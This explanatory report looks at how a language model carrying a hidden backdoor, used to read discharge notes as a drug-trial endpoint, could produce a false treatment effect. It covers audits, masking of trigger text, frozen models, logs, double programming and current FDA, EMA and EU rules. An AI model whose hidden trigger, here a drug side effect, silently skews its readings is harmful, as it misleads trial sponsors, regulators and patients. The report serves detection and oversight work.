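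Different language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share some confident errors, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

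Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Errors that both models share but that are unrelated to poisoning may make a backdoor easier to find, because they lower the disagreement in both arms and so the additional disagreement on notes with the trigger may stand out more. The check fails when both models have the same backdoor, which could happen if both are derivatives of one poisoned model or if their developers trained them on the same poisoned web pages. Using models from two different companies avoids the first risk but not the second, because so much training text comes from the same sources.

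A disagreement also does not show which model is right, so a person has to read the note. The second model is therefore most useful for planning the audit. In the example, people could read all of the roughly 147 notes on which the models disagree and a random 53 of the others. If the models' errors are independent, those 200 readings would narrow the interval from ±0.11 to about ±0.08. The gain would be smaller if the models share errors, but the random readings would still correct, on average, for a backdoor that both models have. A second model cannot replace the human readers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company.

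### Removing hints of treatment

A backdoor triggered by a side effect can't work if the side effect never appears in the model's input. Staff or software could delete mentions of side effects, dose changes and drug names from each note before the model processes it. In the example, removing the trigger from nine out of ten affected patients' notes would cut the false difference from 12.5 points to about 1.3.

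But some of the deleted text may be needed to judge the outcome. Breathlessness and swollen ankles can be side effects of a drug, but they are also symptoms of heart failure. A cautious editor will leave them in, because removing them would make the model less accurate in both arms. Editing software may also miss the same unusual phrase every time, so it will not protect the trial if that phrase is the trigger. If the software is itself a language model, it could also be poisoned.

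There is little direct evidence on how well masking works in trials. Mozer points out that a treatment can change the text itself, which can change the model's accuracy. In a drug trial, side effects can make the notes longer in one arm even after an editor has removed every mention of them. To check for leftover hints, the sponsor can have an independent statistician train a simple classifier to guess the arm from the masked notes. The statistician has to be independent because the check requires the treatment codes. The chatbot trial ran a similar check on doctors' notes. If the classifier beats chance, hints remain, but even if it doesn't, it may have missed a trigger that appears in only a few notes.

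### Freezing the model and keeping logs

Freezing the weights, instructions and settings before unblinding stops a sponsor from picking whichever model gives the most favorable results. It also keeps the audit valid. Mozer notes that companies often update their language models without notice. If people audited the answers of one version and a later version read the remaining patients' notes, the correction would be for the wrong model. However, freezing means the sponsor can't adopt a better model halfway through, and has to process every note again if it finds a serious fault. Freezing also preserves any backdoor already in the model.

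For each patient, a log should hold the exact input, the output, the settings and the hash of the model's files. Someone can then rerun the model and confirm that nobody changed the answers afterwards. Storing the original input matters as much as storing the model. AIM-NASH is consistent on identical images, but its scores matched only 93% to 96% of the time when technicians rescanned the same slides on different days, and 85% to 91% of the time between scanning sites, the EMA reports. An investigator who had only the glass slides could not tell a small alteration to the scores from an ordinary scanning difference.

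Logs take up storage and must be kept secure because they contain patients' records. Their main weakness is that a backdoored model will give the same wrong answers when someone runs it again, so a matching rerun is good evidence against later tampering but no evidence that the original answers were right.

### Independent double programming

In double programming, two programmers each write the analysis from the same plan, without seeing each other's code, and then compare results. Gupta and Stofsel (2025) call this the gold standard for checking the standardised datasets that companies send to regulators, but think newer technology may have made it outdated. The FDA requires companies to validate these datasets and the analyses based on them, but it doesn't require double programming. The method takes roughly twice the programming work, so a sponsor might use it only for the main results,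 in line with the approach in Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023), *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*.

The method should catch a poisoned coding agent that drops patients or swaps the treatment arms, as long as the other programmer does not use the same agent. It would probably have caught the swapped codes in the retracted *JAMA* trial if the second programmer had started from the original treatment list. Both programmers can still misread an ambiguous plan in the same way. They also use the same outcome data, so in the example of the useless drug, two correct programs would both report the false difference.

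Drug companies have long sent staff to hospitals to check trial data against patients' original records, but *Evaluating the evaluators* finds no evidence that these visits are effective and a good deal of evidence that they are not. It recommends testing the checkers on reference datasets that contain known errors.

### Analyses without the model

A sponsor can repeat the main analysis using only the human readings. This removes the model, but with 100 patients per arm the interval of ±0.13 is too wide to confirm most real effects. Outcomes that need no model, such as deaths or laboratory measurements, are available for every patient, but they measure somewhat different effects, since a drug can relieve symptoms without changing either.

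The sponsor can also calculate how large the model's errors would have to be to overturn the result. In the example, the false difference of 12.5 points would stop being significant if the model's errors accounted for about 6 of those points. The audit estimates that they account for 12.5 on average, so the result clearly fails this test. The calculation takes almost no work, but without an audit the sponsor can only guess whether an error of 6 points is plausible.

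Mozer also suggests applying the same method to an outcome that the treatment should not affect. If a heart drug seems to reduce broken wrists, the model's errors probably differ between the arms. This check might reveal a model that reads one arm's notes badly in general, but it would miss the backdoor in the heart trial, which affects only heart failure.

The sponsor should state in the statistical analysis plan which of these analyses is the main one and what it will do if the others give conflicting results.

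## What drug regulators require, and what follows when trial data cannot be trusted

None of the main regulatory texts on AI in drug trials requires or recommends that sponsors check models for backdoors. Several call for records that would make such a check possible, but these texts vary widely in legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Status | On deliberate corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI in drug applications | Recommendations, even once final | Draft of January 2025, not final by July 2026 | Puts cybersecurity out of scope; asks how the company obtained a pretrained model |
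| FDA guidance on AI in medical devices | Recommendations, some on how to meet legal duties | Published as a draft in January 2025 | Names data poisoning and backdoors |
| EMA reflection paper on AI | Not binding; explains the agency's thinking | Adopted in September 2024 | Asks for frozen models, mainly to prevent biased analysis |
| Ten EMA–FDA principles | Not binding | Published in January 2026 | Ask for data provenance and cybersecurity standards; no mention of poisoning |
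| EMA guidance on AI in clinical development | Will be guidance, not law | In preparation in June 2026, due in 2027 | Not yet written |
| ICH E6(R3) | EU law tells sponsors to take account of it; guidance in the US | In effect in the EU, final in the US | Covers the security of trial data and computer systems, not poisoned training data |
| Annex 22 to the EU manufacturing guidelines | Inspectors use these guidelines to judge drug factories | Draft of July 2025, under revision in 2026 | The EMA has asked experts whether it needs wording on tampering |
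| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law | In force since 2024, with duties starting in stages | Names data poisoning, but only for high-risk AI |

### The FDA's drafts for drugs and devices

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision, such as a model that assesses a trial endpoint. It doesn't cover drug discovery, or AI that only saves work without affecting patient safety or the reliability of a study's results.

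The draft's two main concepts are context of use, which is the specific role a model plays in answering a specific question, and model risk. Model risk combines the model's influence (how much the answer depends on it rather than on other evidence) with the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA expects more evidence when the risk is higher.

It illustrates this with two invented cases. In the first, a model alone decides which trial patients can go home after a dose and which need 24 hours of hospital monitoring in case they have a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks images of medicine vials to see whether a factory has filled them to the right level. An error would again be serious, but staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch. This lowers the model's influence,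 so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

A footnote puts cybersecurity outside the draft's scope, although it adds that companies should consider it. The draft discusses biased models but attributes the bias to accidental causes, either limited training data or mistaken assumptions. A sponsor could therefore follow every recommendation without asking whether someone had planted a behaviour in its model.

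The most useful item for detecting tampering covers pretrained models. A company that used one should specify the dataset it was trained on and how the company developed or obtained the model. Users of most open-weight models can't fully describe the training data because the developers haven't published it. The firm in the heart trial could at least report that it obtained its model by downloading a copy that a stranger had modified.

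The FDA's draft guidance on AI in medical devices, from the same month, addresses data poisoning much more directly. It describes it as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data, and warns that attackers could embed backdoors during training or exploit biased pretrained models. The FDA's device centre also helped to prepare the drug draft, so the agency knew of the threat when it left cybersecurity out of that draft.

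The draft device guidance seems to have influenced reviews already. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions on subjects such as data poisoning, even about products that do not connect to the internet. But a model that only reads notes for a sponsor's analysis may not count as a medical device, and if it doesn't, the guidance doesn't apply to it.

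The FDA had not finalised the drug draft by July 2026, 18 months after publishing it. Tala Fakhouri, who helped to write the draft, told PharmaVoice that month that she expected no change in policy on how sponsors use AI, and that even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year. The FDA's drug centre lists a planned draft on AI in manufacturing in its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), and RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the centre added another AI topic in July. The agenda lists only new and revised drafts, so it doesn't show when the existing one will become final.

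Draft guidance can change what companies do even though nobody has to follow it. Fakhouri told the reporter Brittany Trang that companies were reading the guidance as conservatively as possible to avoid risk. If the final version included a sentence on backdoors, many sponsors would probably treat it as a requirement.

Newer FDA pages may be harder to find because the agency now calls AI "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order (FDA, 2026).

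### European guidance and the joint principles

The EMA's 2024 reflection paper is stricter about when a sponsor may change a model. It treats a model that transforms or analyses trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence for approval, the sponsor should specify the model and the data processing in advance and lock both before unblinding. The model may not keep learning during the trial. If the sponsor changes the model after seeing the results, the new analysis does not count as confirmatory evidence.

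A locked model keeps any backdoor it already had. The paper also warns that where AI has a large effect on a regulatory decision, assessors may want the model's architecture, development logs and training data. A sponsor that downloaded a model may have only the architecture.

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), written with the FDA, lists ten principles in two pages. One is that companies should document "data source provenance, processing steps, and analytical decisions" so that others can trace and verify them. Another is that AI should meet cybersecurity standards, but the document doesn't name any. The provenance principle doesn't mention the model's origin, so a sponsor could document every discharge note and still not know who had modified the model used to process the notes.

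The EMA is preparing more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development, but as of June 2026 it was still scoping and drafting it (EMA, June 2026). The agency will first publish a concept paper for comment and aims to finish the guidance in 2027. A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, would require the EMA to write guidance on AI for every stage from preclinical research to monitoring after approval (EMA, February 2026).

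Drug companies have asked for templates, checklists and worked examples. Regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible, because so much depends on context, and that responsibility for compliance stays with the sponsor. The notes of the February and June meetings list many priorities, including validation, documentation and human oversight, but not poisoning or tampering. The concept paper would be a good opportunity to raise these two risks.

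### ICH E6(R3) and Annex 22

ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on running clinical trials, has a section on data governance that applies whatever technology a trial uses. It calls for controls on who can use a computer system, records of who changed which data, and validation in proportion to the system's importance. It also covers security measures such as software updates, monitoring and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system.

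These controls would help catch an employee who altered a model's answers, or replaced its files, during the trial. They are weaker against a model that was already corrupted when it arrived. Validation tests whether a system reliably does what its specification describes, and the heart trial's model would probably pass, since it reads ordinary notes well and gives the same answer every time. Under the guideline, the sponsor decides whether validation should include a search for hidden behaviour.

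Draft Annex 22 covers drug manufacturing rather than trials, but it shows how strictly European regulators were once prepared to limit AI. The draft allowed only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It said generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical" manufacturing applications (quoted in Bioprocess Online, 2025).

The exclusion may not last. The draft received about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. In June and July it held a workshop on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in critical uses. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include whether Annex 22 should address tampering and unauthorised access, or whether Annex 11, the existing text on computer systems, already covers them adequately. Another is how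 a manufacturer can check its suppliers when AI runs on someone else's servers.

Annex 22 was still a draft in August 2026. The draft requires proof that the test data were not in the training data, but *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that users of large language models don't know what the training data were. Sponsors that use these models in trials have the same difficulty. If regulators replace the ban with safeguards, those safeguards will need to deal with deliberate faults as well as invented facts.

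### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which in the Act means tampering with pretrained components used in training. Of the European texts, this comes closest to describing what happened in the heart trial.

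As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

For most trial models, the Act's scope matters more than its dates. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, policing and emergency triage, but not reading outcomes for a drug trial. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. A tool that helps doctors choose a patient's treatment could qualify, but one that classifies discharge notes after patients have gone home probably wouldn't.

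The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A sponsor that built its own endpoint reader might rely on this exemption. The exemption is harder to apply to a general-purpose model from a public hub, because the developer made it for all kinds of users. But a use that falls outside the exemption is not automatically high-risk, so Article 15 would usually still not apply.

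### Applying the FDA's seven steps to the heart trial

The FDA's draft sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible. The table applies them to the model that reads discharge notes in the heart trial. The last column goes beyond the draft's recommendations.

| Step | In the heart trial | Provenance and backdoor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Did heart failure cause this admission? | List the drug's known and suspected side effects, which could act as triggers |
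| 2. Define the context of use | The model alone classifies every note | Identify the exact model by its hash, with any adapter and chat template |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High influence and serious consequences, so high risk | Treat unknown provenance as a reason for stricter checks |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Describe the model, its training data and the tests | Trace every derivative to the original developer; plan scans and tests with side effects added to notes |
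| 5. Carry out the plan | Test the model on suitable notes | Test the same files that will read the trial's notes |
| 6. Document the results | Report the results and any departures from the plan | Include gaps in provenance, scanner settings and unexplained alarms |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Accept it, add evidence or controls, or reject it | Replace a model whose origin nobody can establish |

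A sponsor could easily follow these steps without noticing the problem, as the firm's original test shows. The draft says that test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, and suggests a different clinical trial as one possible source. The firm's 400 notes came from an older trial, so they would seem to meet this recommendation. Under the draft, the company should also explain how the test data apply to the context of use, because a model may do worse when new data differ from old. The firm's test fails on this point because the older notes hardly ever mention the new drug's side effect. But a firm that wasn't thinking about triggers could reply that both sets of notes concern heart patients, and a reviewer might accept that.

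The sponsor can reduce the model's influence in the same way as the vial manufacturer, by having people check a sample. Auditing a sample from each arm would give the FDA evidence that does not depend on the model. The comparison is imperfect because the model would still classify most patients, and the FDA has not said how large an audit would have to be. But the draft already contains the reasoning a sponsor would need to propose one. If people review the model's answers instead of reading the notes independently, the draft recommends testing the people and the model together. Such a test should include planted wrong answers.

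According to a footnote in the draft, some risk assessment methods also consider how easily people could detect the harm. A sponsor could reasonably add this factor to step 3, since a backdoor is harder to detect than most accidental errors. Two models with the same measured accuracy could then deserve different amounts of scrutiny if only one has a known origin.

The draft encourages companies to discuss the model's risk and the plan with the FDA before they carry out the plan. For a trial endpoint, they should do this before the model processes any notes, while the sponsor can still easily replace the model. Companies don't always submit the final report on the model with the application. A company may instead agree to keep the report and provide it on request, for example during an inspection, so the agency might not learn of a gap in provenance until something went wrong.

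The contract research organisation may hold most of this information. Covington's *10 practical takeaways from FDA's biopharma AI guidance* (2025) discusses what the draft means for companies that acquire models from others. A sponsor's contract could require the organisation to name every model it uses, disclose where each came from, keep the files and report any change. Without such terms, the sponsor might be unable to complete even step 2.

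### GVK Biosciences and Synapse Labs

Regulators have no public precedent for a poisoned model, but they have dealt with a single supplier giving unreliable data to many companies. Both cases here involved bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active substance as the original. Staff give volunteers each version and measure the drug levels in their blood. The generic usually passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two versions' levels lies between 80% and 125%. Companies often pay contract research organisations to run these studies, so one site may supply the evidence for hundreds of products.

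In May 2014, French inspectors found that staff at a GVK Biosciences site in Hyderabad, India, had manipulated electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for at least five years. The site used these recordings to monitor volunteers' health, while blood measurements decided whether a generic passed. The EMA still concluded that it could not rely on the site's studies, because the manipulation was systematic, had lasted for years and involved several staff members.

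The EMA reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines, counting a 10-milligram and a 20-milligram tablet separately. More than 300 had enough evidence from other sources to stay on the market. In January 2015 the EMA recommended suspending about 700 others, and it confirmed this in May after some companies asked for a second review. The European Commission made the decision binding across the EU in July, 14 months after the inspection. National authorities could delay a suspension if patients depended on the medicine, and the company then had 12 months to supply new data. The EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective.

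The case of Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, followed a similar course. Spain's medicines agency found irregularities in the company's study data and weaknesses in its documentation and in the computer systems that managed the data. The EMA began a review in July 2023 and recommended in December that countries suspend around 400 generic medicines. It confirmed the recommendation in March 2024, and the Commission made it binding in May. Countries could postpone the suspension of critical medicines for up to two years, but the companies had to submit new bioequivalence data within one year.

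In June 2024, the FDA instead left the approved drugs on the market but told companies that had relied on Synapse's studies to repeat them at other sites. It changed the drugs' rating to "BX", which means the evidence does not show that the generic is equivalent to the brand-name version. Doctors could still prescribe these drugs, but the FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists substitute them automatically for the brand-name version.

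Neither regulator would accept a reanalysis of the old data, because more careful statistics cannot make untrustworthy measurements reliable. Companies needed new studies or sound evidence from other sources.

### A corrupted model that many sponsors share

Suppose researchers found the heart trial's backdoor in a model that 30 sponsors had used. The two cases suggest that serious doubt about the model would be enough for regulators to make each sponsor show that its own result was sound, even without proof that all 30 were wrong. Sponsors with independent evidence would be in the best position, like the makers of the 300 or so products that survived the GVK review. This evidence could be an audit sample or outcomes that no model had read.

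Regulators would first have to find the 30 sponsors, which could be harder than it was for GVK. An application for a generic drug identifies the site that ran the bioequivalence study, but it may not identify a model that a contractor used to process notes. The same backdoor could also be present in derivatives of that model with different names. Bills of materials would help if sponsors kept them and regulators could search them.

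Repairing the results might be much easier than at GVK and Synapse, because a model that misreads a note leaves the note intact. In those cases, the doubts extended to the original measurements, which the companies could not retake. In a trial with 800 patients, two people who each spent ten minutes per patient could reread all the notes in about 270 hours in total, while repeating the trial would take years. Rereading is not enough if the model's output affected what happened to the patients, for instance by determining who could join or what dose they received. It also fails if the model produced the only record, as when software writes up a consultation and nobody keeps the recording.

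Investigators could also learn more from a model than from dishonest staff. The EMA distrusted the whole site because people who falsified heart recordings might have falsified anything else. Investigators can rerun a frozen model on each sponsor's notes, with and without the trigger, to see which results change, but only if the sponsors kept the model and its exact inputs. Many of the 30 trials might be unaffected because their drugs don't cause the side effect. A cautious regulator could still ask for human readings from every trial, since the model might contain a second backdoor that nobody had found.

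When a country suspends one generic, patients can often take another version of the same drug. A new heart drug may have no close substitute, so suspending it could harm people who benefit from it. But the active substance in a generic has usually been known to work for years, whereas a corrupted endpoint makes it uncertain whether the new drug works at all. Regulators would have to weigh these risks during the rereading. In the European cases, patients could keep taking the medicines for most of a year or longer before a binding decision.
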